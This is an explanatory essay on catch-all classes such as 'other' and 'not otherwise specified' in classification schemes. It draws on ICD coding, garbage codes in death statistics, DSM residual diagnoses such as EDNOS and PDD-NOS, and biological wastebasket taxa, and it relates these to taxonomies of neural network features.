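# Catch-all classes in classification schemes, and what they hide in taxonomies of neural network features

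## What is a catch-all class, and why do classification schemes have one?

A catch-all class holds whatever fits none of the named classes in a classification scheme. On forms it usually appears as "other", "miscellaneous" or "none of the above". Hospital records, census tables and library shelves all have catch-all classes, and biologists call theirs wastebasket taxa. The newer schemes that researchers use to sort the internal parts of neural networks have them too.

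A well-known example from medicine is "non-A-non-B hepatitis". In the 1970s doctors could test for two hepatitis viruses, A and B, and they gave this diagnosis to patients who had inflamed livers but tested negative for both. Many of these patients had received blood transfusions. In 1989 researchers identified the hepatitis C virus, which turned out to cause most of these cases. Cimino (1998), in *Desiderata for Controlled Medical Vocabularies in the Twenty-First Century*, argues against renaming the old diagnoses "hepatitis C", because a diagnosis from 1980 establishes only that the patient had hepatitis and tested negative for A and B.

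The other case comes from a neural network. *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, describes a single unit of a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. A scheme with classes such as "programming code", "foreign languages" and "punctuation" has no good place for this unit, so it goes under "other", along with units that respond to one clear thing for which the scheme has no class and units that nobody could make sense of.

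### Two demands on a scheme

Sperberg-McQueen's *Classification and its Structures* defines a class as a collection of objects that share some property. A classification scheme is a set of such classes. Designers usually want the classes to be mutually exclusive, so that no item is counted twice. They also want the classes together to cover every item that a classifier will meet, so that each count can be given as a percentage of all the items.

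Putting each thing in only one class is hard because most things have several properties worth sorting by. The textbook chapter *Understanding Classification* describes the detailed and often arbitrary rules libraries use to decide which subject of a book takes priority. COVID-19 pneumonia raised the same difficulty in the International Classification of Diseases (ICD), the World Health Organization's scheme of codes for diseases and causes of death. The ICD's tenth revision allows each condition only one parent class. *Development of the International Classification of Diseases Ontology (ICDO)* (Wan, Song and colleagues, 2021) points out that the illness could have gone with infectious diseases, viral diseases or diseases of the respiratory system, but it went under "Codes for special purposes".

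Coverage has a cheap solution. Let U be the set of all items and C1 to Cn the named classes. The catch-all class is the complement of the named classes:

R = U − (C1 ∪ C2 ∪ … ∪ Cn)

The catch-all class R contains everything the named classes leave out, so the scheme covers everything by definition, even if the named classes are poor. A scheme with the classes "influenza" and "other" covers every disease, so complete coverage alone doesn't show that the designers understood their subject.

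It follows from the formula that the members of R need not share any property beyond their absence from the named classes. For example, the Brown Corpus, an early computer collection of American English, has a class "Miscellaneous" that contains government documents, foundation reports, industry reports, a college catalogue and a company's in-house magazine. R also changes whenever somebody edits the list of named classes. Adding a class removes the items that fit it from R, and deleting a class returns its members to R, although the items themselves and the label "other" stay the same. Cimino calls this "semantic drift" and attributes it to the fact that a catch-all class can be formally defined only by exclusion. A fall in the number of "other" cases between two editions of a scheme may therefore result entirely from changes to the named classes.

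Sperberg-McQueen gives a formal argument that no scheme is ever complete, however many classes it names. The argument uses a table with a row for every scheme that can be described in words, a column for every object in an endless series, and in each cell the number of the class to which that scheme assigns that object. Changing every number on the diagonal gives a grouping of the objects that differs from every row, so no description in words produces it. The argument shows that every scheme ignores some distinctions, but it does not show that a scheme must leave items without a class, as the influenza example makes clear.

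Catch-all classes usually exist for practical reasons. WHO's *ICD-11 Reference Guide*, the manual for the current revision, requires a place for every condition, but it also lists parsimony among the tests for a new category, since countries have to report on every category. Conditions without a category of their own therefore go into a catch-all class. ICD-11 omits the "other" class where the named classes cover every possibility, as when a condition must be either congenital or acquired. It still includes an "unspecified" class, because the record may not show which of the two it was.

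### Four ways into the catch-all class

That small exception separates two situations that the word "other" tends to cover. In the first, the case is well described but the scheme has no class for it. The standard term for this is *not elsewhere classified* (NEC). In the second, a suitable class may well exist, but the record contains too little information to choose it. This is called *not otherwise specified* (NOS). WHO labels the two residual categories "other" and "unspecified", and its instructions to coders make the same distinction.

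An item can also end up unclassified for two reasons that NEC and NOS don't cover. It may belong to two named classes in a scheme that permits only one, or nobody may have looked at it yet. The hepatitis example can illustrate all four reasons.

| Reason | Example | Usual label | What would move the case out |
|---|---|---|---|
| No class exists | A patient with hepatitis C in 1980, negative for A and B | NEC | A new named class |
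| Too little information | A record that reads only "hepatitis" | NOS | A fuller record |
| True mixture | A patient with hepatitis B and C, where the rules allow one code | Neither fits | A second code, or a class for the combination |
| Nobody has looked | A stored blood sample that no laboratory has tested | Usually NOS | A test |

The last column shows why the four should be kept apart. A committee can empty a catch-all class of its NEC cases by revising the scheme, but the revision won't help classify a record with a missing test result. An untested sample looks like an NOS case in the records, but it may be easy to classify once somebody tests it, whereas a vague record of a patient who died long ago will probably stay vague.

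In practice, labels often don't distinguish "not otherwise specified" (NOS) from "not elsewhere classified" (NEC). Rossander, Wetterbro and Karlsson (2026), in *Terminology binding with SNOMED CT to bridge differences in information structures*, compared an international and a Swedish reporting form for breast cancer pathology. The last option for type of operation was "not specified" on the international form and "other breast surgery" on the Swedish one. Read literally, the first is an NOS answer and the second is an NEC answer, but the researchers judged that a clinician would pick either one in the same situation. The international form stored a code for "not recorded", while the Swedish form stored the general code for an operation on the breast, and no automatic rule could convert one into the other. The researchers knew of no internationally agreed advice on how to handle this.

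Vague records can also end up outside the catch-all class. Coders file "pharyngitis" with no further detail under acute pharyngitis, because that is what doctors commonly mean by the word. Before the ICD's eighth revision, they coded an aortic aneurysm with no stated cause as syphilitic. WHO warns readers of its statistics that some cases in a seemingly specific category were recorded less specifically. The size of an "unspecified" class is therefore a lower limit on how many records lack detail.

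Sperberg-McQueen's remedy is to give the classifier several special values instead of one, among them "unknown (but applicable)", "does-not-apply" and "disputed". Recording these distinctions takes little effort during coding, but they usually can't be recovered later if they were left out.

### Who ends up in "other"

The sociologists Geoffrey Bowker and Susan Leigh Star made the catch-all class a subject of study in its own right, beginning with their 1999 book *Sorting Things Out*. They call such classes "residual categories", which *Enacting silence* (Star and Bowker, 2007) defines as categories that a given classification system cannot formally represent. They were interested in the people placed in these categories, and in the silence around them when an information system cannot record what they are.

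Star (2010), in *Residual Categories*, argues that somebody, often the designer of a form, has to decide that certain information is irrelevant or out of scope, even if nobody later remembers who did. Once a catch-all class exists, people treat it as a convenience that lets them get on with their main problem, and they seldom investigate it. Her chief example is the early AIDS epidemic. One of the first names for the disease tied it to gay men, so people who had caught it from blood transfusions or as health care workers did not fit, and they remained "unknown" or "not elsewhere categorized" for several years. Their cases were evidence against the working theory, but the record-keeping made them easy to set aside.

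Star also distinguishes two purposes a scheme may serve, which are producing totals and watching for a single dangerous event. The Australian and New Zealand classification of occupations had 77 NEC classes when she wrote, and an occupation went into one of them if too few people held it. This rule is sensible for labor statistics. But she observes that it makes "Prime Minister" an insignificant residual, and that a medical scheme built the same way would do the same to a rare case of bubonic plague, so it would fail someone watching for such a case.

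She chose her cases because something important was in the catch-all class, so they don't show how often that happens. Most of the occupations in those 77 classes are presumably just uncommon jobs. But the point about rare events does not depend on how often this happens. If designers put items in the catch-all class because they are rare, important rare items will go there too.

### The case against having the class at all

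Builders of ontologies have a more radical objection. In computing, an ontology is a formal description of the kinds of things in a domain and the relations between them, which software can reason over. Robert Stevens and Duncan Hull argue in Ontogenesis' *There is no “other” category* (2010) that nobody can say what a class called "unknown" or "other" means, because its contents keep changing as knowledge grows. Their example is the functions of gene products (mostly proteins). A philosophical realist would add that a protein labelled "unknown function" does have a function, so the label describes what people know and not the protein.

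They also argue that the class is unnecessary. If no specific function fits, the curator can file the protein under the parent class, "molecular function". That classification is true and stays true when someone later adds more specific classes. The list of subclasses stays open as long as the ontology has no *covering axiom*, a statement that the subclasses together make up the whole of the parent. SNOMED CT, a large clinical terminology used internationally, follows the same policy. According to SNOMED International's *Medical Vocabularies*, a training guide based on the January 2026 editorial rules, SNOMED CT allows no codes with the phrase "not elsewhere classified", because each new specific code narrows what such a code includes.

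In practice, a coder with a death certificate has to put the case somewhere today. WHO makes this the main difference between a terminology and a classification. A terminology covers only what has already been entered in it, while a classification's residual classes let it take any case that arrives, including a disease nobody has seen before. The parent-class solution meets this need only partly. The protein filed under "molecular function" might have a well-studied function that the ontology lacks, or a function that no one has studied, and the bare parent class does not distinguish them. To address this, Stevens and Hull want the curator to attach a note in the first situation and the maintainers to amend the ontology, which is good advice for a project with active maintainers.

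The two camps disagree less than they seem to, because either can calculate the total for a catch-all class by subtracting the subclass totals from the parent total, provided the subclasses do not overlap. They disagree about whether to write "other" on the individual record. The ontology builders have the better argument there, because "other breast surgery", unlike "operation on the breast", makes sense only beside the list it was chosen from. ICD-11 partly accommodates both camps. It keeps residual classes for statistics and gives each condition it lists its own identifier, which preserves the detail even when the condition has no class of its own.

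### Missing at random

Suppose a scheme has a catch-all class and someone wants to draw conclusions about all the items. The usual shortcut is to assume that the unclassified items resemble the classified ones in the respects that matter. Statisticians discuss this assumption under the name *missing at random*. (The technical definition, which goes back to Donald Rubin in 1976, is somewhat weaker: whether a value is missing may depend on other facts in the record, such as age, as long as it does not also depend on the missing value.)

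In an invented example set in 1980, tests assign 800 of 1,000 hepatitis patients to type A or type B, and the other 200 are classed as non-A-non-B. The infection becomes chronic in 24 of the 800, or 3 percent. At the same rate, 6 of the other 200 would have a chronic infection, for a total of 30. But hepatitis C becomes chronic in more than half of the people who catch it. If the infection becomes chronic in 120 of the 200, the true total is 144, almost five times the estimate.

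In general, if a share c of the items has a named class, and the property of interest occurs at rate p1 among those and at rate p0 in the catch-all class, the overall rate is

p = c × p1 + (1 − c) × p0

Someone who knows nothing about p0 can say only that it lies between 0 and 1. In the example, the number of chronic infections could then be anywhere from 24 to 224. As a share of all items, the width of this range is 1 − c, the size of the catch-all class. That uncertainty is tolerable when the class holds 2 percent of the items, but some taxonomies of neural features leave a quarter to a half unclassified.

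How believable the assumption is depends on why the items are unclassified. If a clerk lost 200 files by accident, the missing patients are probably much like the others. For NEC cases, the assumption is suspect from the start. The hepatitis C patients were unclassified because they had a different virus, which is also why they fared worse. For items that nobody has examined, the assumption is safe if people chose the ones they did examine at random, but not if they chose the easiest cases.

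### Neurons, features and the tools that label them

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. It has hidden layers between its input and output, and each unit in a hidden layer is called a *neuron*. A neuron multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds up the results, applies a fixed function and passes on a single number, its activation. Researchers say that a neuron fires when its activation is well above zero. Training sets the weights without anyone assigning each neuron a role, so people have to find out afterwards what each one responds to.

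A *feature* is a property of the input or of the computation that the network represents, such as "French text". Features and neurons need not match one to one. The neuron that responds to citations, dialogue, web requests and Korean is *polysemantic*, meaning that it responds to several seemingly unrelated things. A common explanation is that networks represent more features than they have neurons, so they spread each feature over many neurons, with different features sharing neurons. Researchers disagree about how much of a network works this way.

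The *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is a tool for pulling such mixtures apart. It is a second, smaller network that learns to rewrite the activations of the first. If x is the list of activations in some layer at one point in a text, the SAE approximates it as

x ≈ b + f1·d1 + f2·d2 + … + fm·dm

Here b is a constant, each d is a fixed direction from a large dictionary, and each f is a strength that is zero or positive. Training moves the approximation toward x while keeping nearly all the strengths at zero, so a handful of directions has to account for each x. Each entry in the dictionary is a *latent*. The *reconstruction error* is the part of x that the sum fails to reproduce. Researchers treat a latent as a candidate feature. It is only a candidate because training rewards accuracy and sparsity and does not test whether the latent corresponds to anything a person would recognize.

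Dictionaries contain thousands to millions of latents, too many for people to read through, so researchers use *automated descriptions*. A program collects passages in which a neuron or latent fires strongly and marks where in each passage this happens. A language model reads these examples and writes a short label, such as "dates in legal documents". Another model can check the label by using it alone to predict where the neuron or latent will fire in new passages. Because the method relies heavily on the strongest examples, a label may fit those but not describe what the neuron or latent does when it fires weakly.

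A feature taxonomy then sorts the units into classes, often on the basis of these labels, and a latent can reach the catch-all class in any of the four ways. It may track something real for which the scheme has no class, fire too rarely to provide enough examples to judge by, be polysemantic, or lie outside the sample that anyone has described. A latent that belongs in the catch-all class can also end up in a named one, because a language model asked for a label will nearly always produce one, however thin the evidence. Unexplained aneurysms were once classified under syphilis in much the same way.

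## What has medicine done with diagnoses and causes of death that fit no category?

The International Classification of Diseases began in 1893 as a list of causes of death, and doctors and coders have been assigning cases to its catch-all classes ever since. The count under a catch-all label can fall because someone finds out what the unclassified patients have, because a committee moves the threshold of a named class to take in more people, or because a committee renames the catch-all class. Only the investigation produces new facts about the patients.

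### How the ICD builds its catch-all codes

An ICD-10 code starts with a letter and two digits, which stand for a category such as "abnormalities of forces of labour" (O62). A further digit after a point marks the subdivision. Usually, .8 is for cases that the doctor described but that have no subdivision of their own, and .9 is for cases without further detail. The ICD-10 index from CDC, the US public health agency, lists abnormal labor of a "specified type NEC" (not elsewhere classified) under O62.8 and abnormal labor with no further description under O62.9.

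The convention has exceptions, which cause trouble for anyone who counts vague records by their last digit. In the diabetes categories, .8 means "with unspecified complications" and .9 means "without complications", which is a definite finding. The code R99, "other ill-defined and unspecified causes of mortality", combines both kinds of residual case. A category can also run out of digits. One with eight named subdivisions has none left for a ninth, so a newly recognized condition may have to share .8 with everything else there.

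In ICD-11 the residual codes end in letters instead, Y for "other specified" and Z for "unspecified". The listing on Find-A-Code, a code lookup site, has four numbered types of intestinal *E. coli* infection, followed by 1A03.Y for other specified types and 1A03.Z for unspecified ones. An infection that a laboratory identifies as enteroaggregative *E. coli*, a recognized type without a number in that list, belongs under Y, while one reported only as "*E. coli*" belongs under Z.

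The separate letters let WHO see whether a residual class is growing because no named class fits (Y) or because the records lack detail (Z). This works only if coders use the two letters correctly, and the breast surgery forms described earlier give some reason to doubt that they do.

COVID-19 is the best-documented recent example of a new disease entering the records through a residual class, in this case a surveillance category outside the ICD. After the SARS epidemic of 2003, China asked its hospitals to report cases of "pneumonia of unknown etiology". In late December 2019, hospitals in Wuhan used this category to flag four patients with links to a seafood market, who turned out to have COVID-19. The category was useful because health officials were supposed to investigate each report promptly. ICD-10's code for unspecified pneumonia covers far more patients, and hardly anyone reads those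 records one by one.

ICD-11 took effect in January 2022, and countries are adopting it slowly. WHO's *ICD-11 Fact Sheet* (2026) lists 132 countries at "various stages of implementation", which can mean anything from early preparation to daily use. WHO's online service processed 70,000 death certificates in the three months before the fact sheet came out. That is roughly half a percent of the deaths in a quarter, since about 60 million people die each year, although countries can also code without the service. The Pan American Health Organization (PAHO, 2026) finished training mortality coders from 18 countries in July. Germany has no date for the change. The responsible federal agency first has to assess the effects, including those on payments to doctors and hospitals, according to Deutsches Ärzteblatt's *ICD-11* (2026), a news report of December 2. Most of what researchers know about vague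 causes of death therefore still comes from ICD-10 and the revision before it.

### Garbage codes in death statistics

National statistics give each death a single underlying cause, the disease or injury that started the chain of events leading to death, but doctors often write down something else. *Algorithms for enhancing public health utility of national causes-of-death data* recounts that Christopher Murray and Alan Lopez introduced the term "garbage coding" in 1996 for assigning deaths to causes that are not useful for public health analysis. They introduced it as part of the Global Burden of Disease (GBD) study, which estimates deaths and illness around the world. Some practitioners find the term insulting, but no alternative has caught on.

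*Public health utility of cause of death data* (Johnson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2021) classes a code as garbage if it names something that nobody dies of, such as senility or back pain. Codes that are too vague, such as cancer of an ill-defined site, also count. So do codes that name a late step in the chain of events leading to death, such as sepsis or heart failure, and omit what caused it. Garbage codes are therefore a broader group than the ICD's own catch-all codes. Heart failure, for example, has a clear medical meaning and its own code, I50, but it doesn't identify the underlying cause of death, which the statistics are meant to record.

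The GBD study sorts garbage codes into four classes by how much they leave open.

| Class | Where the true cause may lie | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Anywhere: infections and maternal, newborn or nutritional conditions; noncommunicable diseases; injuries | Sepsis |
| 2 | Within one of those three broad groups | Unspecified unintentional injury |
| 3 | Within one family of diseases | Cancer of ill-defined site |
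| 4 | Within one disease | Unspecified stroke |

Classes 1 and 2 are "major" garbage codes. They accounted for 16.9 percent of the registered deaths that Johnson and colleagues analyzed, and the yearly share stayed between 13.5 and 18.4 percent from 1980 to 2019. The GBD study grades a country's data by multiplying the share of deaths that the country registers by the share of registered deaths without a major garbage code. A country that registers 90 percent of its deaths and gives 20 percent of those a major garbage code scores 0.9 × 0.8, or 0.72.

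The major share varies much more between places than over time. In 2015 it ranged from 3.7 to 67.3 percent across locations. It tends to fall as income and education rise, but wealth explains only part of the variation. *Life expectancy and disease burden in the Nordic countries* reports that in 2015–16 the GBD study reassigned 4 percent of deaths in Finland, 15 to 16 percent in Denmark, Norway and Sweden, and 34 percent in Greenland. Finland isn't richer than its neighbors, so its doctors and coders must be doing something differently.

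Between 2018 and 2023, Norway replaced paper death certificates with an electronic form that suggests codes as the doctor types and prompts the doctor for a more specific cause if the one entered is ill-defined. *The impact of transition from paper to electronic death records* (Forthun, Ellingsen and colleagues, 2026) covers all 248,225 deaths with a registered cause in those years. The share with any garbage code, major or minor, fell from 25.6 to 21.5 percent. After adjustment for age, sex and place of death, electronic certificates were 21 percent less likely than paper ones to receive a garbage code.

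This reform identified some cases in the sense that it got more detail from doctors. But almost nine-tenths of the fall in the share of garbage codes came from minor codes, those in classes 3 and 4. Unspecified pneumonia and unspecified stroke fell most, and for these the doctor may well have known the missing detail or been able to look it up. Major codes fell only from 14.2 to 13.7 percent, and R99, the code for unknown causes, became more common. The fall also doesn't show how often the added detail was correct, because a drop-down menu makes it easier to choose a specific cause whether or not the evidence supports it.

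Norway's certificates also contain information that the statistics don't use. In 24.4 percent of the garbage-coded deaths, the certificate listed at least one informative code elsewhere. The remaining three-quarters had none, so finding a more informative cause would have required going back to the medical records or the certifying doctor.

*Regional and educational disparities in inaccurately coded deaths in Sweden, 1997–2023* (Gray, Allebeck and colleagues, 2026) examined 2.5 million deaths. The share assigned garbage codes of any of the four classes fell only slightly, from 29.0 percent in 1997 to 25.5 percent in 2023, but this national total hides drift within age groups. Among people aged 90 and over, the share fell from 48.0 to 32.5 percent, while among those under 40 it rose from 19.1 to 31.2 percent.

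The Swedish results also suggest that garbage codes are not assigned at random. After adjustment for age, sex and region, people with the least education were about 13 percent more likely to receive one than people with the most. A researcher who discards the garbage-coded deaths therefore loses a larger share of deaths among the least educated.

Any count of garbage codes depends partly on who draws up the list. The GBD study treats ICD-10's codes for accidental drug poisoning (X40 to X44) as garbage codes, but WHO does not regard them as ill-defined. Forthun and colleagues found a recent rise in garbage codes among Norwegians aged 20 to 49, but it was less apparent when they took these codes off the list.

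### How the Global Burden of Disease study reassigns the deaths

The GBD study reassigns garbage-coded deaths to plausible underlying causes, a step called redistribution. The simplest method divides them among causes in proportion to the deaths whose cause is known. Johnson and colleagues report that the study used this method for 39.6 percent of garbage-coded deaths from 1980 to 2019.

Suppose a country records 1,000 deaths: 400 from heart disease, 300 from cancer, 100 from injuries and 200 from ill-defined causes. Heart disease makes up half of the 800 deaths with a known cause, so it receives half of the 200, or 100 deaths. Cancer receives 75 and injuries 25. The new totals are 500, 375 and 125. Each cause has the same share as it had among the 800, so the calculation adds no information about what caused the other 200 deaths.

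Now suppose that 160 of the 200 ill-defined deaths were accidental drug overdoses, which ICD-10 counts with injuries, and that the other 40 followed the usual pattern. The true number of injury deaths is then 100 + 160 + 5 = 265, more than twice the estimate of 125. The estimates also wrongly attribute 140 deaths to heart disease and cancer. A health minister who relied on them would spend too little on overdose prevention.

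The GBD study reduces this kind of error by redistributing deaths separately for each age group, sex, place and year. In the example, suppose the overdose victims were all under 50, and the recorded deaths in that age group were 10 from heart disease, 10 from cancer and 80 from injuries. Redistributing the 160 deaths in proportion to those figures assigns 128 to injuries. The other 40 ill-defined deaths were of older people, and nearly all are assigned to heart disease and cancer.

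| Cause | Recorded | Spread in proportion | Spread within age groups | True number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 400 | 500 | 438 | 420 |
| Cancer | 300 | 375 | 333 | 315 |
| Injuries | 100 | 125 | 229 | 265 |
| Ill-defined | 200 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Splitting by age recovers most of the missing injury deaths because age helps identify which deaths were overdoses. It would not help if overdose victims died at the same ages as everyone else. Johnson and colleagues acknowledge that the method relies on the "strong assumption" that every cause it targets is equally likely to be recorded under the garbage code.

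For sepsis, heart failure and other late steps in the chain, the study uses a better source. Some countries release all the causes written on each death certificate, so researchers can see how often sepsis accompanies each underlying cause. Let D be the estimated number of deaths from a cause and s the fraction of those deaths that involve sepsis. The share of the sepsis-coded deaths that goes to cause c is

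share of c = (s_c × D_c) / (sum of s × D over all causes)

In a hypothetical example, pneumonia kills 1,000 people, 30 percent of them with sepsis, and diabetes kills 2,000, 5 percent of them with sepsis. Pneumonia then accounts for 300 sepsis deaths and diabetes for 100, so pneumonia receives three-quarters of the deaths coded only as "sepsis". It would receive one-third if those deaths were divided in proportion to each disease's total deaths.

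This method covers 32.2 percent of garbage-coded deaths. The certificates come from only 11 countries and territories, and a statistical model extends the fractions to the rest of the world, mostly using a measure of health care quality. The values of D come from the GBD study's own estimates. If the study has overestimated deaths from some cause, the formula assigns too many sepsis deaths to that cause, and the error carries over into the next round. Johnson and colleagues point out this circularity.

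Certificates can't be used to reassign deaths from unspecified stroke, because a doctor who writes the specific type has no reason to write the vague one too. The study instead relies on specific diagnoses becoming more common as vague ones become rarer. It models the mix of stroke types in each population, then adjusts the result toward what it would be if only 1 percent of stroke deaths were unspecified. The study uses methods of this sort for 27.8 percent of garbage-coded deaths. The last 0.4 percent are attributed to conditions such as anemia, and the study divides these deaths among the underlying diseases according to how much disability each disease causes through the condition.

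Reassigning deaths from garbage codes can change the rankings substantially. In the United States in 2015, it moved ischemic stroke from 28th to 5th among causes of death, and opioid use disorders from 141st to 16th. Much of the opioid jump probably reflects a change in how overdoses are described, because American certificates had already recorded many of them as accidental drug poisoning, and the GBD study counts those codes as garbage.

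Sometimes researchers know what a code contains and don't need a general formula to reassign its deaths. In China, 96 percent of deaths from chronic pulmonary heart disease develop from chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD). *Mortality trends for ischemic heart disease in China* treats the heart condition as a garbage code and moves all its deaths, 6.43 percent of the total, to COPD. Spreading them proportionally over all causes would have assigned thousands of lung disease deaths to cancers, strokes and accidents.

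*Redistributing deaths by ill-defined and unspecified causes on cancer mortality in Brazil* describes a more general method, published by França and colleagues in 2014. It starts by investigating some of the deaths with ill-defined codes, then uses the causes found to divide up the rest. This is the only method here that finds out what was in the class. It still assumes that the ill-defined deaths nobody investigated resemble those that were investigated, but this is a weaker assumption than supposing that unexplained deaths resemble explained ones.

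Redistribution by formula, by contrast, may give a country better totals, but it doesn't identify what any individual died of. The GBD study also still needs catch-all classes. *Global burden of 292 causes of death in 204 countries and territories* (Naghavi, Kyu and colleagues, 2025) includes a class called "other unspecified infectious diseases". Deaths in this class rose from 72,500 in 1990 to 117,000 in 2023, while deaths in the group of infections that includes it, among them measles, tetanus and meningitis, fell by more than half. Some of the rise comes from a larger and older world population. After adjusting for that, the death rate rose by about 18 percent, though the uncertainty is wide enough to allow for a fall.

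### Eating disorder not otherwise specified

Psychiatrists rarely have a blood test or scan that settles a diagnosis, so their classes depend heavily on criteria chosen by a committee. In the United States and in much research elsewhere, those criteria come from the American Psychiatric Association's *Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders* (DSM). DSM-IV appeared in 1994 and DSM-5 in 2013. DSM-IV gave its broad groups of disorders a class labeled "not otherwise specified" for people who were clearly ill but did not meet the criteria for any named disorder.

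Anorexia nervosa and bulimia nervosa were the only named classes of eating disorder. All other eating disorders were classed as "eating disorder not otherwise specified", or EDNOS. This class included women who met every criterion for anorexia except that they still menstruated, people who binged and purged less than twice a week, and people who binged without purging.

Eating disorder not otherwise specified (EDNOS) was meant to be a residual class, but most patients with an eating disorder received that diagnosis. In *The severity and status of eating disorder NOS*, Fairburn, Cooper and colleagues (2007) used standardized instruments to assess 170 consecutive patients with an eating disorder and found that 60.0 percent had EDNOS. *Clinical characteristics and distinctiveness of DSM-5 eating disorder diagnoses* puts the usual share at 50 to 70 percent in outpatient and specialist care.

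Despite its name, the class held mostly NEC cases. Fairburn and colleagues knew a great deal about their patients but had no specific class for them. The label may have done some harm, because "not otherwise specified" suggests an incomplete record or a mild case. Fairburn and Bohn (2005), in *Eating disorder NOS (EDNOS)*, observed that researchers tend to neglect residual diagnoses. They found no research on the treatment of EDNOS, even though it was the most common eating disorder in routine practice. Clinicians treating EDNOS had to rely on studies of bulimia or anorexia without knowing whether the results applied.

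That hope was partly reasonable, because the EDNOS patients in the 2007 study closely resembled those with bulimia in the nature, duration and severity of their symptoms. But when Fairburn and colleagues slightly relaxed the criteria for the named disorders, they could reclassify few of the patients. Evidently, many people in the class weren't near misses. Fairburn and Bohn had already proposed a new diagnosis, "mixed eating disorder", for people who combine features of anorexia and bulimia in some other way.

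DSM-5 mostly moved thresholds instead. It dropped the requirement that women with anorexia have stopped menstruating, and it lowered the minimum frequency of binges in bulimia from twice a week to once. It also made binge eating disorder a separate diagnosis. DSM-IV had listed it in an appendix for further study, and researchers had spent years describing the people who had it. Of the changes to eating disorder diagnoses, this one comes closest to identifying what was in the catch-all class.

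DSM-5 split the remaining cases into two categories. Clinicians use "other specified feeding or eating disorder" (OSFED) when they state why the patient fits no named disorder, for instance "atypical anorexia nervosa" for someone who has all the features of anorexia but isn't underweight. They use "unspecified feeding or eating disorder" (UFED) when they give no reason, perhaps because a patient in an emergency room hasn't had a full assessment. DSM-5 made the same division throughout the manual, and it matches the Y and Z codes of ICD-11 fairly well. With OSFED, unlike EDNOS, the reason goes into the record, so a later committee can count how many patients had atypical anorexia.

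Caudle, Pang and colleagues (2015), in *A retrospective study of the impact of DSM-5*, applied both sets of criteria to the records of 285 patients at an Australian clinic. They note that the criteria for the residual class did not change between the two editions, so any difference in its size must come from changes to the named classes, as the formula for a catch-all class implies. In such comparisons, the residual share has generally fallen under DSM-5, in some samples from near 60 percent to about half that, which still leaves many patients in the class.

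This seems at odds with what Fairburn and colleagues found when they adjusted the criteria. How far the share falls depends on which thresholds change, by how much, and who attends the clinic. It will fall a lot at a clinic where many patients binge without purging, because DSM-5 gave those people their own diagnosis, and less at one whose patients have mixed symptoms.

Someone who binged and purged once a week would have been diagnosed with EDNOS in 2012 and bulimia in 2014 for the same symptoms. So the fall, whatever its size, doesn't mean that anyone learned something new about the patients who moved. A study that compares bulimia patients from before and after 2013 is comparing groups defined by different criteria, and so is one that compares EDNOS with OSFED. Many people with a DSM-IV eating disorder also changed diagnosis over time without any revision of the manual, so even a well-recorded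 EDNOS diagnosis could depend on the month of the assessment.

### Pervasive developmental disorder not otherwise specified

The catch-all class for autism changed over a longer period. The revised third edition of the DSM, published in 1987, divided the pervasive developmental disorders into autistic disorder and a residual class, "pervasive developmental disorder not otherwise specified" (PDD-NOS). DSM-IV added three named disorders, of which Asperger's disorder became the best known. *The Diagnosis of “Pervasive Developmental Disorder Not Otherwise Specified”*, a literature review, observes that fewer cases should meet the DSM-IV definition of PDD-NOS than the earlier one. In 1994, a child with good language and marked social difficulties could move from PDD-NOS to Asperger's disorder with the same symptoms.

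DSM-IV described PDD-NOS loosely, as a condition similar to autism that falls short of the full criteria, and set no minimum number of symptoms. According to the review, clinicians gave the diagnosis to children who had too few symptoms for autism, had unusual symptoms, lacked symptoms in a required area, or developed the condition too late in childhood. These children had little in common except that they didn't qualify for another diagnosis, and two clinicians could easily disagree about the same child.

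Because of a wording error, the 1994 text allowed the diagnosis for a child with any one of three features: serious problems in social interaction, serious problems in communication, or stereotyped behavior. The editors had meant to require social problems and at least one of the other two. Their correction in 2000 narrowed the class without changing its name.

*Investigating the borders of autism spectrum disorder* reviews 81 studies with 6,644 children diagnosed with PDD-NOS. These children generally had milder difficulties than children with autistic disorder and fewer associated disorders, except for schizophrenia and mood disorders, which were more of a concern. Treating the class as simply "mild autism" would lead a clinician to watch less for all associated problems, including those two.

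In 2013, DSM-5 merged PDD-NOS with autistic disorder, Asperger's disorder and childhood disintegrative disorder into a single diagnosis, autism spectrum disorder. Clinicians were to give the new diagnosis to anyone who already had a well-established old one, but children assessed for the first time faced a different threshold. *Autism Spectrum Disorder in Children Adopted After Early Care Breakdown* notes that children in the old PDD-NOS category count as having autism spectrum disorder only if they meet the criteria in two areas, social communication and restricted or repetitive behavior. The study's research algorithm had defined PDD-NOS by scores for social and communication problems, with no separate requirement for repetitive behavior. Two children with the same symptoms could therefore receive different diagnoses if one was assessed in 2012 and the other in 2014.

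DSM-5 created a new diagnosis, social (pragmatic) communication disorder, for people who have lasting trouble with the social use of language but lack the repetitive behavior seen in autism. It also kept residual classes for neurodevelopmental disorders in general. So some children who would once have been diagnosed with PDD-NOS went into the autism spectrum, some into the new disorder and some into another catch-all class.

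The merger also changed the autism class, which absorbed most of the children with PDD-NOS. Adding them raises the number of people diagnosed with autism and, if their cases were milder on average, lowers the average severity. Neither change is evidence that autism itself has become more common or milder. According to the literature review on the 6,644 children, atypical forms of autism are more common than typical ones, and nobody knows how well treatment recommendations developed for typical cases suit atypical ones. Researchers could identify most children with atypical forms by their label under DSM-IV, but under DSM-5 they have to check each child's symptom records, if those exist.

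## What has biology done with organisms and genes that fit no group?

Biologists who classify organisms hold that the members of a group should share an ancestor, whereas the committees behind the DSM could move the border between two diagnoses by agreement. This outside standard lets biologists recognize a catch-all class even when it has an ordinary scientific name. Genes pose a different problem, because researchers can often tell which genes are related without knowing what any of them does.

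### Wastebasket taxa

A *taxon* is a named group of organisms at any level, from a species to a kingdom. Biologists call a taxon a *wastebasket taxon* when its members share little beyond a superficial likeness or the lack of some trait. In the eighteenth century, Carl Linnaeus, the founder of modern biological naming, put animals without a backbone or jointed legs in a class called Vermes ("worms"), which included snails, jellyfish and starfish as well as earthworms.

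A wastebasket taxon rarely has "other" in its name. Nineteenth-century paleontologists assigned the bones of many large meat-eating dinosaurs from different countries and periods to the genus *Megalosaurus*. Anyone who took the genus at face value would have inferred that one kind of animal had lived across all those places and periods, when there had been several. A count of unclassified fossils would have missed these doubtful cases because they were in a named class, like the aneurysms that coders filed under syphilis.

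Most taxonomists now accept only *clades*, groups made up of one ancestor and all its descendants. The lack of a trait is weak evidence for a clade, because distant lineages can lack the same trait if neither ever had it or if each lost it separately.

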